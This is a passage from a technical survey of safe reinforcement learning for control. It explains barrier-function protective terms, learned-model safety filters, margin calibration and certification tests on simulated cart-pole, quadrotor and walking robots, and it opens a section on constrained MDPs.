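It is zero at the origin, where the controller is trying to bring the state, and still infinite on the boundary. Cohen and Belta call it a Lyapunov-like control barrier function. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity used in stability proofs, and it too is zero at the target and never negative. The complete control law is

u = k(x, t) − c g(x)ᵀ∇B(x)ᵀ,

where k is the learned law and c is a positive gain. The gradient of B is zero at the origin, so the added term does not push the system off its target. Calculating the term takes h and g, but not the unknown drift f.

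Consider a single state variable that must stay between −1 and 1, with g = 1 and h = 1 − x². The slope of the barrier is then B′ = 4x³/(1 − x²)³. If the drift and the learned law together push the state outwards at speed 1, the barrier changes at the rate

dB/dt = B′ − cB′².

The outward push contributes B′ to the rate of change of B, and the protective term contributes −cB′², so the protective term outweighs the push once B′ exceeds 1/c. With c = 0.001, B still rises by 244 per time unit at x = 0.9, but falls by about 10,000 per time unit at x = 0.95.

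The general proof has the same structure. Along the motion,

dB/dt = ∇B(f + gk) − c‖∇B g‖².

Near the boundary, ∇B grows without limit while f + gk stays finite. The harmful part of dB/dt therefore grows at most in proportion to the size of ∇B, while the protective part grows with its square, so dB/dt tends to minus infinity. The state cannot reach the boundary, because B would have to rise to infinity while it is falling, so the interior of the safe set is forward invariant.

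The proof assumes that the drift and the learned command stay finite up to the boundary, although the designer need not know their bounds. Cohen and Belta ensure this for the learned command by confining the actor's weights to a bounded set. The proof also assumes that the actuator can supply any input the formula produces, and that the input appears in the barrier's first time derivative (relative degree one).

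The stated assumptions are slightly too weak on this last point. They require g to be non-zero everywhere and ∇b g to be non-zero near the boundary, but the squared term dominates only if ‖∇B g‖ stays at least a fixed fraction of ‖∇B‖. For a box, Cohen and Belta would add up one barrier per face, and the ratio of ‖∇B g‖ to ‖∇B‖ can then fall to zero near a corner. For example, if a single input pushes two state variables equally hard in opposite directions, their contributions cancel wherever both are equally close to their upper limits, so the protective term is zero there no matter how close the state is to the corner.

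### Learning safely, or learning to be safe

Learning and protection are also kept separate in the training data. The real machine always runs with the protective term, which distorts the Bellman error measured along its path. The critic therefore also learns from simulated points around the current state, where the learned law is applied without the term and leaving the safe set does no damage. Whether the critic converges still depends on excitation and on conditions that Cohen and Belta acknowledge cannot be guaranteed in advance, but a failure to converge no longer endangers the machine.

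They compared this design with one that puts the barrier in the cost. The simulated system was

dx₁/dt = −0.6x₁ − x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁³ + x₂u,

with three unknown drift constants and the safe region x₁ + x₂² ≤ 1, the same curved region that Ogri and colleagues used later. With the protective term and a gain of 1, the state reached the origin without leaving the region. The same learner without the term also reached the origin, but it violated the constraint several times on the way. A third version had no protective term and added 20B to the running cost instead. It left the region early in the run and only afterwards settled on a safe control law. The state had approached the boundary faster than the critic could learn that the boundary was expensive.

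The protected and unprotected paths were almost identical until the state came close to the boundary. In another test, with the non-convex region x₁ ≤ 1 + x₂², a gain of 0.001 was enough to keep the state inside. The system does not strictly satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because the input has no effect where x₂ = 0, which includes the boundary point (1, 0). At that point the drift alone carries the state inwards, an exception Cohen and Belta allow. They report one run per controller and region and do not compare total costs, and neither region is a box.

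In another of their simulations, the protective term had the side effect of trapping a robot that had to reach the origin from behind a circular obstacle. Under the exact optimal law for the obstacle-free problem plus the protective term, the robot stopped behind the obstacle, where the two commands cancelled. The learning controller also got stuck at first, but its weights kept changing and it eventually found a way round, though the theory does not guarantee such an escape.

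### Choosing the gain

The learned law and the protective term can also cancel near a face of the box. In the one-variable example with an outward push of 1, the state comes to rest where cB′ = 1.

| Gain c | Resting position | Steepness of the protective term there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 21 |
| 0.001 | 0.92 | 41 |

With a gain of 1, the learner cannot move the state past 0.48 without a larger input, which reduces performance whenever the best path runs near a face of the safe region. With a gain of 0.001, it can use most of the interval, but the protective term takes effect only close to the boundary and then grows steeply. Cohen and Belta warn that a very small gain can lead to large, rapidly changing inputs that a real actuator cannot supply.

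With a digital controller, the state can also leave the safe region when the gain is at either end of its range. Suppose the controller updates its command every 0.2 time units. With a gain of 0.001, the protective push at x = 0.88 is only 0.24, so the state moves to 1.03 before the next update. With a gain of 1, the first protective command in a run starting at x = 0.9 is −425, which would push the state out through the opposite face. The proof rules out both failures only because it assumes that the command changes continuously.

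The gain also affects the stability result. The state and the weights end up near their ideal values, within a distance that depends on the largest barrier gradient along the path. Satharasi and colleagues point out that this gradient may be hard to bound near the boundary. Cohen and Belta suggest that a small gain helps satisfy the conditions, but a small gain also lets the state reach places where the gradient is larger. In the example, lowering the gain does not reduce the protective command at rest, because cB′ is 1 in every row of the table.

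### A gain that follows the state

Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin (2023), in *Lagrangian-based online safe reinforcement learning for state-constrained systems*, replace the fixed gain with one that the controller recalculates from the current state. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, which is zero at the origin, positive elsewhere and infinite on the boundary. For a box with limits −aᵢ and aᵢ on each state variable, it is

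B_f(x) = Σ ln( aᵢ² / (aᵢ² − xᵢ²) ).

Each logarithm covers two opposite faces of the box, and the sum of the logarithms is one smooth function for the whole box. The controller searches for the optimal command among those that do not increase B_f. This condition is stricter than staying in the box because it forbids some outward movements even near the centre, where a control barrier function would allow them.

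A Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on breaking the condition, turns this into a formula. (Constrained reinforcement learning uses the same device for an expected cost.) With a running cost of Q(x) + ½uᵀRu, the solution is

u = −R⁻¹gᵀ(∇V* + λ∇B_f), with λ = max(C/D, 0).

Here C is the rate at which B_f would change under the performance part of the command alone, and D = ∇B_fᵀgR⁻¹gᵀ∇B_f is how much each unit of λ lowers that rate. If C is negative, B_f would fall anyway, so the protective term switches off. Otherwise λ is just large enough to keep B_f constant.

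C depends on the optimal cost V* and the drift, both of which the controller is still learning. Computing C from the current estimates can give it the wrong sign, which switches the protection off when it is needed. Suppose dx/dt = θx + u, the limits are −1 and 1, and the actor's command is −x. If the true θ is 2 and the estimate is 0, the controller calculates that the state is moving inwards at speed x and sets λ to zero, when the state is actually moving outwards at speed x. Starting from 0.5, the state reaches the face at x = 1 after 0.69 time units unless the estimate improves in time.

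To prevent this, Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin replace the maximum with a smooth function that always lies above it, such as the softplus σ(z) = k ln(1 + e^(z/k)), and add a constant:

λ̂ = σ( Ĉ/(D + k₁) ) + 2σ(0)M/m + k₂.

Ĉ is the estimate of C, and k, k₁ and k₂ are small positive settings. M is an upper bound on the size of the matrix gR⁻¹gᵀ over the safe set, and m is a positive lower bound on its smallest eigenvalue. The multiplier can no longer reach zero. In the example, k = 0.1, k₁ = k₂ = 0.01 and M = m = 1, so the multiplier is always at least 0.15. Even if the estimate of θ stays at 0, the state stops at about 0.82.

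The result combines a constant gain with a part that grows as the estimated danger rises. The designer still has to choose the settings, and smaller ones again let the state get closer to the face. The full method, which Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin call actor-critic-identifier-Lagrangian, also contains an identifier that estimates the drift. They argue that the method interferes less than a fixed gain when the learned command is already safe. In simulations of two systems, covering a convex and a non-convex constraint, they found that it reduced the total cost. Any comparison with a fixed gain depends on the value chosen for that gain, since a fixed-gain controller can be conservative or have almost no effect.

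The approach has since spread to tracking problems. *Safety Aware Continual Reinforcement Learning-Based Output Tracking Control of Nonlinear Continuous-Time Systems* (Ganie and Jagannathan, 2026) combines barrier Lyapunov functions with the same optimality conditions to keep a system's output in a safe set. It reports an 80% performance improvement over recent methods on a two-link arm.

### The arm that had too few motors for its proof

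Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin (2022) had earlier tested a box directly in *Safe reinforcement learning control for continuous-time nonlinear systems without a backup controller*. They simulated a two-link arm whose joint angles and angular velocities all had to stay between −5 and 5, in radians and radians per second. They used the same sum of logarithms as the barrier but fixed the multiplier at 100. The critic, with 30 hidden neurons, and the identifier, with five, started from random weights between −1 and 1. Unlike Mahmud and colleagues' theorem, the method assumes no fallback controller.

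In the comparison, a 2013 actor-critic-identifier method with no safety term violated the limits within the first two seconds of training, while the new controller kept all four state variables within them. This result is good evidence that an unprotected learner is dangerous early in training, but weaker evidence for the safety proof, which does not apply to this arm.

The proof bounds B_f by the larger of its starting value and a constant. The constant is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of gR⁻¹gᵀ, so that eigenvalue must be positive. Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin infer that it is positive from the assumption that g has full rank, but this follows only when the system has at least as many inputs as state variables. The arm has two motors and four state variables, so gR⁻¹gᵀ is a four-by-four matrix of rank two. Its smallest eigenvalue is therefore zero, which makes the bound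 infinite.

A torque acts directly only on a joint's velocity, so multiplying ∇B_f by gᵀ keeps the velocity part and discards the angle part. The protective term therefore does not depend on how near a joint is to its angle limit, and acts as extra friction. With the arm straight and moving slowly, it gives the second joint roughly 25 times its natural friction. This can prevent an overshoot, but friction cannot hold a joint in place against a steady push. For the double integrator in the unit box, the corresponding term with λ = 100 is −100v/(1 − v²). If the learned law applies a constant force of 1, the mass moves at a speed of 0.01 and crosses the position limit about 100 time units after leaving the centre.

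The arm probably stayed within its angle limits because the learned law pulled it towards the origin and friction kept it slow. The 2023 method does not remove the obstacle, because its formula divides by m and no positive m exists for such an arm. Cohen and Belta exclude this case by requiring a relative degree of one. To protect an angle, the designer has to include speed in the barrier, as the stopping-distance barrier and the high-order CBF do.

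### When the input has a limit

None of these proofs covers a limited input. In the example with θ = 2, holding the state at 0.82 takes a command of −1.63. If the actuator can supply at most 1 in either direction, the recoverable set is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. At its edge, B_f is only 0.29, so the barrier has barely risen before the state becomes unrecoverable. The designer would have to place the barrier at the edge of the recoverable set, but that edge depends on the unknown θ.

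A November 2026 method includes input limits but gives up some of the separation between safety and learning. Vu (2026), in *Safety-Critical Koopman-MPC-Initialized Practical Fixed-Time Integral Reinforcement Learning*, aims to handle an unknown drift, state constraints and input limits together, and to bring the state near its target within a time that does not depend on the starting point. The method estimates the drift from stored data and uses the estimate to construct a suitable cost function. The barrier is part of that cost, so safety again depends on what the critic has learned, a dependence Cohen and Belta set out to remove.

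Randomly chosen initial weights produce random first commands. Vu tries to make the early phase safer by choosing the weights with the help of model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead. The planner uses a Koopman model, a linear model fitted to data in an enlarged set of coordinates. Vu describes the benefit as a higher probability of stability, which does not rule out violations during learning.

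Another option is to change the task when the actuator reaches its limit. *Barrier Integral Control for Global Asymptotic Tracking of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2024) presents a controller that keeps the state of a system with unknown dynamics inside a predefined funnel. It also presents an extension that modifies the reference to account for input saturation. The extension suits a machine whose limits are defined relative to a path it can follow more slowly, rather than by a joint stop or a wall, which doesn't move when the reference changes.

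## Filtering every action through a barrier condition with a learned model: cart-pole and quadrotors

A protective term changes the learner's command by a fixed formula, and its safety proofs assume that the actuator can deliver any resulting command. A barrier filter instead predicts the next state under the proposed action and checks the barrier condition on that prediction. If the action meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest action that meets the condition and respects the actuator's limits. The filter's reliability depends on the accuracy of its predictions, which have to come from data when the machine has no accurate model.

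### The smallest change that satisfies the condition

Finding the nearest permitted action is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, used such programs to combine barrier conditions with control objectives, with cars in mind. For a learning controller in a box, the program is to minimise

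‖u − u_L‖² + λ(ξ₁ + … + ξ_J)

subject to one inequality for each protected face j,

predicted h_j(next state) + ξ_j ≥ (1 − η)h_j(current state) + ρ_j,

with ξ_j ≥ 0 and u within the actuator's limits. Here u_L is the learner's proposal, h_j is the distance to the face, and η sets how fast the machine may approach it. The margin ρ_j absorbs model error. The slack ξ_j allows a shortfall at a price λ, so that the program has a solution even when no admissible action satisfies every inequality.

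In an example with one state variable, x, the next state is x + 0.1u and the upper limit is 1. At x = 0.9, the distance to the limit is 0.1. With η = 0.2, the distance after the step must be at least 0.08, so the filter allows u up to 0.2. If the learner proposes 1, the filter reduces it to 0.2, but a proposal of −0.5 passes unchanged. Adding a margin of 0.01 raises the required distance to 0.09 and lowers the largest permitted action to 0.1.

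Suppose that the true input gain, the number that multiplies u, is 0.6 instead of 0.1. Without the margin, the action 0.2 takes the state to 1.02, outside the box. With the margin, the action 0.1 takes the state to 0.96, which is inside, but only by luck. The prediction was wrong by 0.05, five times the margin, and the remaining distance to the boundary is half of what the barrier condition requires. The error is 0.5u, so it grows with the action, and a margin of 0.01 covers it only for actions up to 0.02.

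The filter needs slack when the actuator is too weak to meet the margin. If u must lie between −1 and 1 and the margin is 0.15, the required distance is 0.23, but full reverse achieves only 0.2. The filter then returns u = −1 with a slack of 0.03, and the guarantee does not hold for that step. The penalty λ on slack must be high enough that the filter uses slack only when no allowed action satisfies the barrier condition. For a proposed action of 1 and no margin, any λ above 16 gives the correct action of 0.2, while λ = 10 gives 0.5 and an unnecessary slack of 0.03.

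Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) brought this filter into reinforcement learning in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*. Their model has a known part, which may be inaccurate, and an unknown part that a Gaussian process estimates from data. This statistical method gives a best estimate and a standard deviation at every state. The margin is a multiple of the standard deviation (two for 95% confidence), so it shrinks as data accumulate.

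In the main test, a simulated pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, although the filter's model overstated both its mass and its length by 40%. Two standard learning algorithms kept the pendulum inside the limits throughout training with the filter, but broke them badly without it. Under the first policy, the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the safe region, but by the last policy it no longer had to intervene.

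The pendulum test is easier than the 40% errors make it look. The torque needed to hold a pendulum at a given angle is proportional to its mass times its length, so the initial model overstated that torque almost twofold, and the filter would push back harder than necessary near the limit. The actuator could also supply more than three times the torque that gravity exerts near the limit. The theory does not quite cover this test, because it assumes that the model's error depends only on the state. A wrong mass also changes the effect of the torque, so the error depends on the action too.

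### A linear model with extra coordinates

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, built the filter on a model learned entirely from data, and then examined what happens to its margins during reinforcement learning. Their Koopman model, like the one Vu uses for planning, replaces the state with a longer list of numbers z whose motion is nearly linear:

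next z ≈ Az + Bu.

Extra coordinates can remove a nonlinearity. Suppose next x₁ = 0.9x₁ and next x₂ = 0.5x₂ + x₁² + u. The x₁² term is nonlinear, but y = x₁² follows next y = 0.81y, so x₁, x₂ and y together evolve exactly linearly. For most machines, no finite set of extra coordinates makes the motion exactly linear. Kushwaha and Biron therefore use 64 to 256 radial basis functions as extra coordinates, each depending only on the distance from one chosen state, and fit the matrices A and B to recorded motion by a form of least squares.

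The list z still contains the original state variables, so the distance to each face of the box is a linear function of z, and the filter remains a quadratic program. Solving it takes less than 0.2 milliseconds on one processor core.

A quadrotor's altitude limit has relative degree two, like other position limits on machines driven by forces. Kushwaha and Biron therefore pair it with a composite barrier that includes the speed:

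α(p − p_min) + β dp/dt.

In two of their tasks, where a robot must keep clear of walls, α is 1 and β is 0.5 seconds. The robot may then approach a wall at up to twice its distance from the wall per second. This barrier is half the high-order barrier dh/dt + α₁h with α₁ = 2.

The barrier condition is guaranteed to hold at the next step if the filter uses no slack and the model's error towards the face is no larger than the margin. If the state is already outside the safe region, the filter requires only that the violation not grow, so it does not bring the machine back inside.

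### How a 95% margin came to cover 3% of steps

Kushwaha and Biron set each margin at the 95th percentile of the model's errors on held-out data. The margins covered 94% to 96% of steps in new episodes from the controller that had collected the data, close to the intended 95%. Coverage was much lower for the controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The median was 31% for controllers tracking a three-dimensional path with a quadrotor. The worst quadrotor controller, from a task in a vertical plane, had 3% coverage.

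The cause was weak excitation. The data came from a trained controller, with random noise of standard deviation 0.02 added to its actions. The actions had a spread of about 0.11, so only (0.02/0.11)², or about 3%, of their variance was independent of the state. Least squares could therefore hardly separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state that prompted it.

In the scalar example, suppose all the data come from the control law u = −2x. Then x + 0.1u and 0.6x − 0.1u both equal 0.8x, so both formulas fit the data perfectly, but the second has an input gain of the wrong sign. At x = 0.9, an action of 2 takes the real state to 1.1. The wrong formula predicts 0.34, so a filter that used it would let the action through. The 3D quadrotor's model had the same fault. Its estimates of how the four motors affect vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%, and the last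 error means that one motor's gain had the wrong sign.

If the model has the wrong sign for the effect of an action, a larger margin can even cause a violation. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a one-dimensional example in which the state x must stay at or above zero. The model is dx/dt = u, but the true system is dx/dt = −(1 + x)u. The calibration data come from the constant action u = −0.3, which raises x in the true system, so every calibration run is safe. A margin of about 1.34 covers 90% of runs lasting two time units. With this margin, the filter applies positive actions to keep x away from zero, but these actions lower x. At x = 0.5, the filter applies u = 1.09, and x falls at a rate of 1.63. Almost every starting state leads to a violation within the two time units.

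Kushwaha and Biron tried three remedies on quadrotors that had to hold a position:

- Stronger excitation. Raising the noise to 0.3 cut the error in the gains to 0.1% in the vertical plane and to at most 25% in three dimensions. For the 3D controllers whose actions differed most from the data, coverage rose from between 17% and 52% to between 83% and 98%.
- A larger margin with the old model. Recalculating the margin on the new controller's own episodes restored the coverage, but the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13.
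- A new model from the new controller's data. This gave a coverage of 96%, for that controller.

The larger margins left the actuators too little room. Kushwaha and Biron measure this room with an authority ratio, which is the change in the barrier that the actuators can make in one step, measured from the middle of their range, divided by the margin. In the scalar example, where actions lie between −1 and 1 and the margin is 0.01, the ratio is 10. At a face of the safe region, the filter must increase the predicted distance from that face by the full margin, which is impossible if the ratio is below 1. They treat a ratio below 2 as a warning, and the larger margins reduced the ratios for the altitude limits to 0.71 and 1.9.

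They therefore rebuilt the models with the stronger noise. Median coverage on the four quadrotor tasks rose to between 88% and 96%, though coverage for the worst controller was still only 18%. On two simulated running robots, Walker and HalfCheetah, which had to obey a speed limit, median coverage reached just 64% and 53%, probably because the model represents foot contacts poorly. For these robots, they also adjusted the margin during training, raising it after each error it failed to cover and lowering it by one nineteenth as much after each error it covered. Walker broke the speed limit on 31.9% of steps with a fixed margin and 2.4% with the adjusted one, while HalfCheetah broke it on 72.3% of steps with a fixed margin and almost none with the adjusted one.

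Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues keep the model and change the margin gradually. After each batch of episodes, they measure the error q that covers the desired share of runs, and choose the next margin r′ so that

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where r is the current margin and κ bounds how much the error can grow when the margin changes. If r = 0.10, q = 0.13 and κ = 0.25, the smallest valid choice is 0.14. With high confidence, the next batch of episodes then keeps the chosen level of safety. But the designer has to know κ, whose general bound grows exponentially with the length of an episode, and their convergence result requires it to be below one third.

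The filter cannot protect the machine until the model exists, so stronger excitation during data collection adds a risk that the coverage figures don't measure. The quadrotor data came from controllers already trained by reinforcement learning, with strong added noise that made episodes more likely to diverge. The cart-pole data came from 50,000 random actions. Random pushes kept Anderson's pole up for only about 12 steps, so on a real cart-pole, data collection alone could cause thousands of falls. Once the filter was running, the controller learned but the model stayed fixed.

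### When the filter stops the learning

During training, the filter may change the learner's proposed action before it reaches the machine, so the designer has to decide whether the critic should evaluate the proposed action or the one the machine receives. Kushwaha and Biron treat the filter as part of the machine, so their critic estimates the long-run reward of proposing an action, including the effect of any correction.

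*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) describes a weakness of this arrangement called action aliasing. In the scalar example, the filter turns every proposal between 0.2 and 1 into 0.2. All these proposals lead to the same next state and reward, so an accurate critic gives them the same value. The actor improves by following the slope of the critic's estimate, which is zero here, so an actor that proposes 0.8 gets no indication of which way to move.

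On the cart-pole, this completely stalled 4 of 10 training runs. Their returns (total rewards per episode) stayed between 8 and 32, while the other six runs reached about 136. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run.

The alternative is to make the filter the last layer of the actor and calculate the slope through it. Markgraf and colleagues show that this does not remove the problem. A small change to an unsafe proposal in the direction of the correction does not change the filtered action, so the slope is again zero, this time regardless of the critic. In their experiments with deterministic policies, some runs with the filter inside the actor failed to converge, whereas those with the filter in the environment did not have this problem.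 They attribute the difference to the critic's inaccuracy, which leaves some slope where an exact critic would have none. The stalled cart-pole runs show that a designer cannot rely on this inaccuracy.

Kushwaha and Biron cured the stalls with a penalty on corrections. They subtract

w‖(u_L − u)/Δ‖²

from the reward, where u is the action after filtering, Δ is half the actuator's range, and w is 0.3. In the scalar example, a proposal of 1 then costs 0.19 and a proposal of 0.5 costs 0.03, so the critic's estimate slopes back towards the permitted actions. All four stalled runs recovered and reached returns between 134 and 137. The weight needs some care, since one run recovered only partially with w = 1. The choice of action for the critic also mattered. When the critic evaluated the filtered actions instead of the proposals, one of five runs on the cart-pole tracking task still stalled, despite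 the penalty.

The penalty comes from earlier work on a different problem, a learner's dependence on its filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated quadrotor with a predictive filter, which plans 20 steps ahead instead of using a barrier. Only 0.22% of training steps broke a limit, compared with 67% to 83% without the filter. Part of this difference arose because the path the quadrotor had to follow went beyond its position limits. With a penalty weight of 0.1, removing the filter after training reduced the average return from 213 to 11. With a weight of 10, the average stayed at 211 after removal, but the quadrotor still broke its limits.

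*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning through a filter need not reduce performance if the filter is perfect, meaning that it changes an action only if that action could take the machine out of the recoverable set. The best policy for the filtered machine then earns as much reward as the best safe policy. But the proof assumes that the learning algorithm converges, and in the stalled runs it did not. Barrier filters are also stricter than perfect ones. In the scalar example, the filter forbids an action of 0.5, even though that action would take the state to 0.95, where an action of zero would hold it indefinitely.

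### Results on the cart-pole and quadrotors

Kushwaha and Biron tested the complete method on six simulated tasks from the benchmark Safe-Control-Gym. A cart-pole, a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane (2D) and a quadrotor flying freely (3D) each had to hold a position in one task and track a path in another. The learner was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that encourages varied actions while it learns. The three baselines were SAC without protection, one that subtracted a fixed penalty for each violation, and one that used a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the penalty during training, aiming to keep violations within 1% of steps. They trained each method five times and tested each resulting controller for 50 episodes.

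The table gives the average return, followed by the percentage of episodes that broke a limit protected by the filter.

| Task | Barrier filter | Fixed penalty | Lagrange multiplier | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, holding | 136 / 0 | 118 / 6.0 | 136 / 3.6 | 137 / 32.4 |
| Cart-pole, tracking | 136 / 0 | 136 / 1.2 | 137 / 9.6 | 141 / 58.0 |
| 2D quadrotor, holding | 218 / 0 | 215 / 0 | 218 / 0 | 218 / 0 |
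| 2D quadrotor, tracking | 214 / 0 | 209 / 0 | 217 / 0.8 | 220 / 39.2 |
| 3D quadrotor, holding | 223 / 0 | 214 / 0 | 218 / 0 | 222 / 2.8 |
| 3D quadrotor, tracking | 213 / 0 | 192 / 0 | 204 / 0 | 212 / 2.0 |

With the filter, no test episode on any of the six tasks broke a protected limit. The cart-pole results are the clearest evidence that the filter helps, because both cost-based baselines sometimes failed there. A better-tuned penalty would have narrowed the gap. With ten times the weight, the fixed penalty also kept the cart-pole safe, at a return of 135, but the same weight cut the quadrotors' returns by 44% to 61%. Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that their method still needs tuning, but of the barriers and margins instead of the penalty. The result also depends on the learning algorithm. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another standard algorithm, the filter left 6% of the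 3D episodes unsafe.

In 3D, violations are much more frequent once the unprotected limits are included. The benchmark limits every state variable, but the filter covered only some of them, and in the 3D tracking task it protected only the altitude floor. The filtered controllers spent 6.3% of steps outside at least one limit when holding a position and 12.6% when tracking. These violations involved speeds, angles and rotation rates, and were about as common as with no protection (7.0% and 12.2%). Both cost-based baselines had no violations because their costs covered every limit.

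Those violations also seem to explain why the filter had higher returns than the Lagrangian baseline in three dimensions. When Kushwaha and Biron added a Lagrange multiplier to the filtered learner, the violations disappeared and the returns fell to 219 and 204, almost the same as the baseline's 218 and 204. The combination still had an advantage on the cart-pole, where, like the filter alone, it had no unsafe episodes.

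During training, the filter reduced violations but did not eliminate them. On the 2D tracking task, where it covered every limit that the benchmark scored, there were 5.7 violations per 1,000 training steps, compared with 13.8 for the fixed penalty and 24.5 for the Lagrange multiplier. That is still more than 1,100 violations over a 200,000-step run. On the cart-pole tracking task, the filter's rate was 8.0, compared with 10.4 for the penalty and 11.3 for the multiplier. In three dimensions, the filter's total was close to that of unprotected SAC.

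These figures replace those in two earlier versions of the study, which Kushwaha and Biron withdrew after an audit. The earlier versions claimed a 96.8% reduction in violations on quadrotor tracking, but that number was distorted by starting states outside the limits and by a path that broke the speed limit.

### Certifying a controller on fresh episodes

Fifty episodes without a failure are limited evidence of safety, because a controller that fails in 5% of episodes has a 7.7% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of completing all 50. The per-step margins also don't guarantee safety over a whole episode. If an episode has 250 steps and the filter has eight inequalities, keeping the total chance of an error that the margins don't cover below 5% by adding up the individual chances would allow one miss in 40,000. Estimating such a rare error takes at least that many comparable samples.

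Kushwaha and Biron test the finished controller directly. They freeze the policy, fix a list of margins from large to small, and run n new episodes with the first margin. If k of these are unsafe, they calculate the probability that a controller with a risk of exactly 5% would have k or fewer unsafe episodes. If this probability is at most 5%, the margin passes and they test the next one on new episodes. They stop at the first failure and use the last margin that passed.

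For 100 episodes, a controller with a 5% risk has

- no unsafe episodes with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.006
- exactly one with probability 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ = 0.031.

One unsafe episode in 100 passes the test because the total is 0.037, below 0.05. Two would fail because the total rises to 0.118. The test also allows at most 4 unsafe episodes in 200, or 8 in 300.

Testing several margins does not raise the chance of a false certificate, because the margins are tested in a fixed order. To certify any margin whose risk is above 5%, the procedure must pass the earliest such margin on the list, which happens with probability at most 5%. This argument assumes nothing about the model, but it requires independent episodes from the conditions in which the machine will operate. The certificate no longer applies once the policy changes, so the procedure gives the second kind of promise, a bounded probability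 of an unsafe episode, only for the finished controller.

With 300 episodes per margin, all 40 SAC controllers trained with the filter passed, including those for the two running robots, and so did 28 of the 40 PPO controllers. Most of the failures were quadrotor controllers with a true risk of about 3% or 7%. A controller with a 3% risk meets the 5% standard, but more than half the time it has more than 8 unsafe episodes in 300. When each certified controller was run for another 200 episodes, none was unsafe in more than 4% of them. The cart-pole needed a second list of margins because the largest margin on the first list made the inequalities conflict. For the two lists together, the chance of a false certificate is at most 10%.

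The SAC controllers for the cart-pole and quadrotors passed with the margin set to zero. Coverage hardly mattered for the finished quadrotor controllers, because they spent at most 3% of steps close enough to a barrier for the margin to matter. They also rarely needed the filter, since at most 2.1% of episodes on any quadrotor task were unsafe without it. The cart-pole controllers depended on the filter. Without it, 29.5% of episodes were unsafe when holding a position and 15.3% when tracking.

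The running robots were almost always near their speed limit and needed up to four times the margin used in training. For Walker, the larger margin cut the average return from 2,546 to 318, because the certified controllers stayed safe largely by moving slowly.

The same test works for controllers trained without a filter. Of 120 baseline controllers, 78 passed without a filter and 114 passed after Kushwaha and Biron added one. All ten unprotected cart-pole controllers failed until they added the filter, which lowered return slightly.

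### A heavier quadrotor and a narrow corridor

A certificate does not cover a machine that has changed since the test. When Kushwaha and Biron made the 3D quadrotor 5% heavier, it fell below the altitude floor in every episode of both tasks. Unprotected SAC and the Lagrangian baseline also failed every time, while the fixed penalty failed in 65% and 73% of episodes. The thrust could vary by only 10% around the level needed to hover, so the added weight used up half of the extra thrust available above that level.

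The learned model did not cause these failures. The quadrotor still failed every time when the filter used the benchmark's own physical equations, whose prediction errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller, though those equations described the original quadrotor rather than the heavier one. On the cart-pole, a one-step delay made 93% and 100% of episodes unsafe when the filter used the benchmark's equations, and the SAC baselines failed in at least 77%.

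Larger margins helped the heavy quadrotor when the certification tests included extra weight. Kushwaha and Biron repeated the certification with a random disturbance in each episode, such as extra weight, a delay or a constant downward force. They certified 19 of 20 quadrotor controllers, and the certified margins in 3D were mostly two to eight times the original margins. Between 0% and 16% of the 3D episodes with extra weight were still unsafe. No margin was enough for the cart-pole, because the delay alone made about a third of the episodes with these mixed disturbances unsafe.

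In the last two tasks, a simulated robot could push only in the direction it faced, and the filter enforced every limit. When the robot had to circle inside a square, no test episodes with the filter were unsafe, and all ten controllers passed certification. The Lagrangian baseline was unsafe in 11% of episodes and the fixed penalty in 3%.

In a narrow corridor, the filtered SAC controllers were unsafe in 26% of episodes, compared with 16% for the Lagrangian baseline, and none could be certified. To avoid a wall, the robot had to turn before pushing, and a filter that looks one step ahead cannot plan this. Increasing the margin only increased the slack. The authority ratio was 0.91 in the corridor and 1.38 in the square, where the filter worked. Both values are below the warning level of 2, so the check would have flagged both tasks.

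## Charging a cost for leaving the region: constrained reinforcement learning

Unlike a barrier filter, constrained reinforcement learning does not need a model to predict the next state. The designer assigns a cost to every step outside the safe region, and the learner finds out by trial and error which actions lead to these costs, even when the costs come much later. The learner has to leave the region to learn this.

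### From a box to a budget

A Markov decision process describes a learning task by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and a reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework from Altman's work in the 1990s, adds a cost c for each step and a budget d. The learner looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

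where J_r is the expected total reward of an episode and J_c is its expected total cost.

To represent the box as a cost, the designer sets c = 1 at every step where any state variable is beyond its limit and c = 0 otherwise, so J_c is the average number of steps per episode outside the box. The theory usually discounts later costs, but with a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 would count for less than a hundredth of one at the start. The benchmark results below use the undiscounted total instead.

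The meaning of the budget depends on whether an episode continues after a violation. Anderson's trials ended at the first failure, so no trial could have had a cost above 1, and the average cost would have equalled the share of trials that failed. The common benchmarks let the episode continue and typically allow a cost of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps. Under that budget, a policy that spends 25 steps of every episode outside the box counts as safe, although every episode contains a violation. The cost of a step is also the same whether the robot is a millimetre or a metre beyond the limit.

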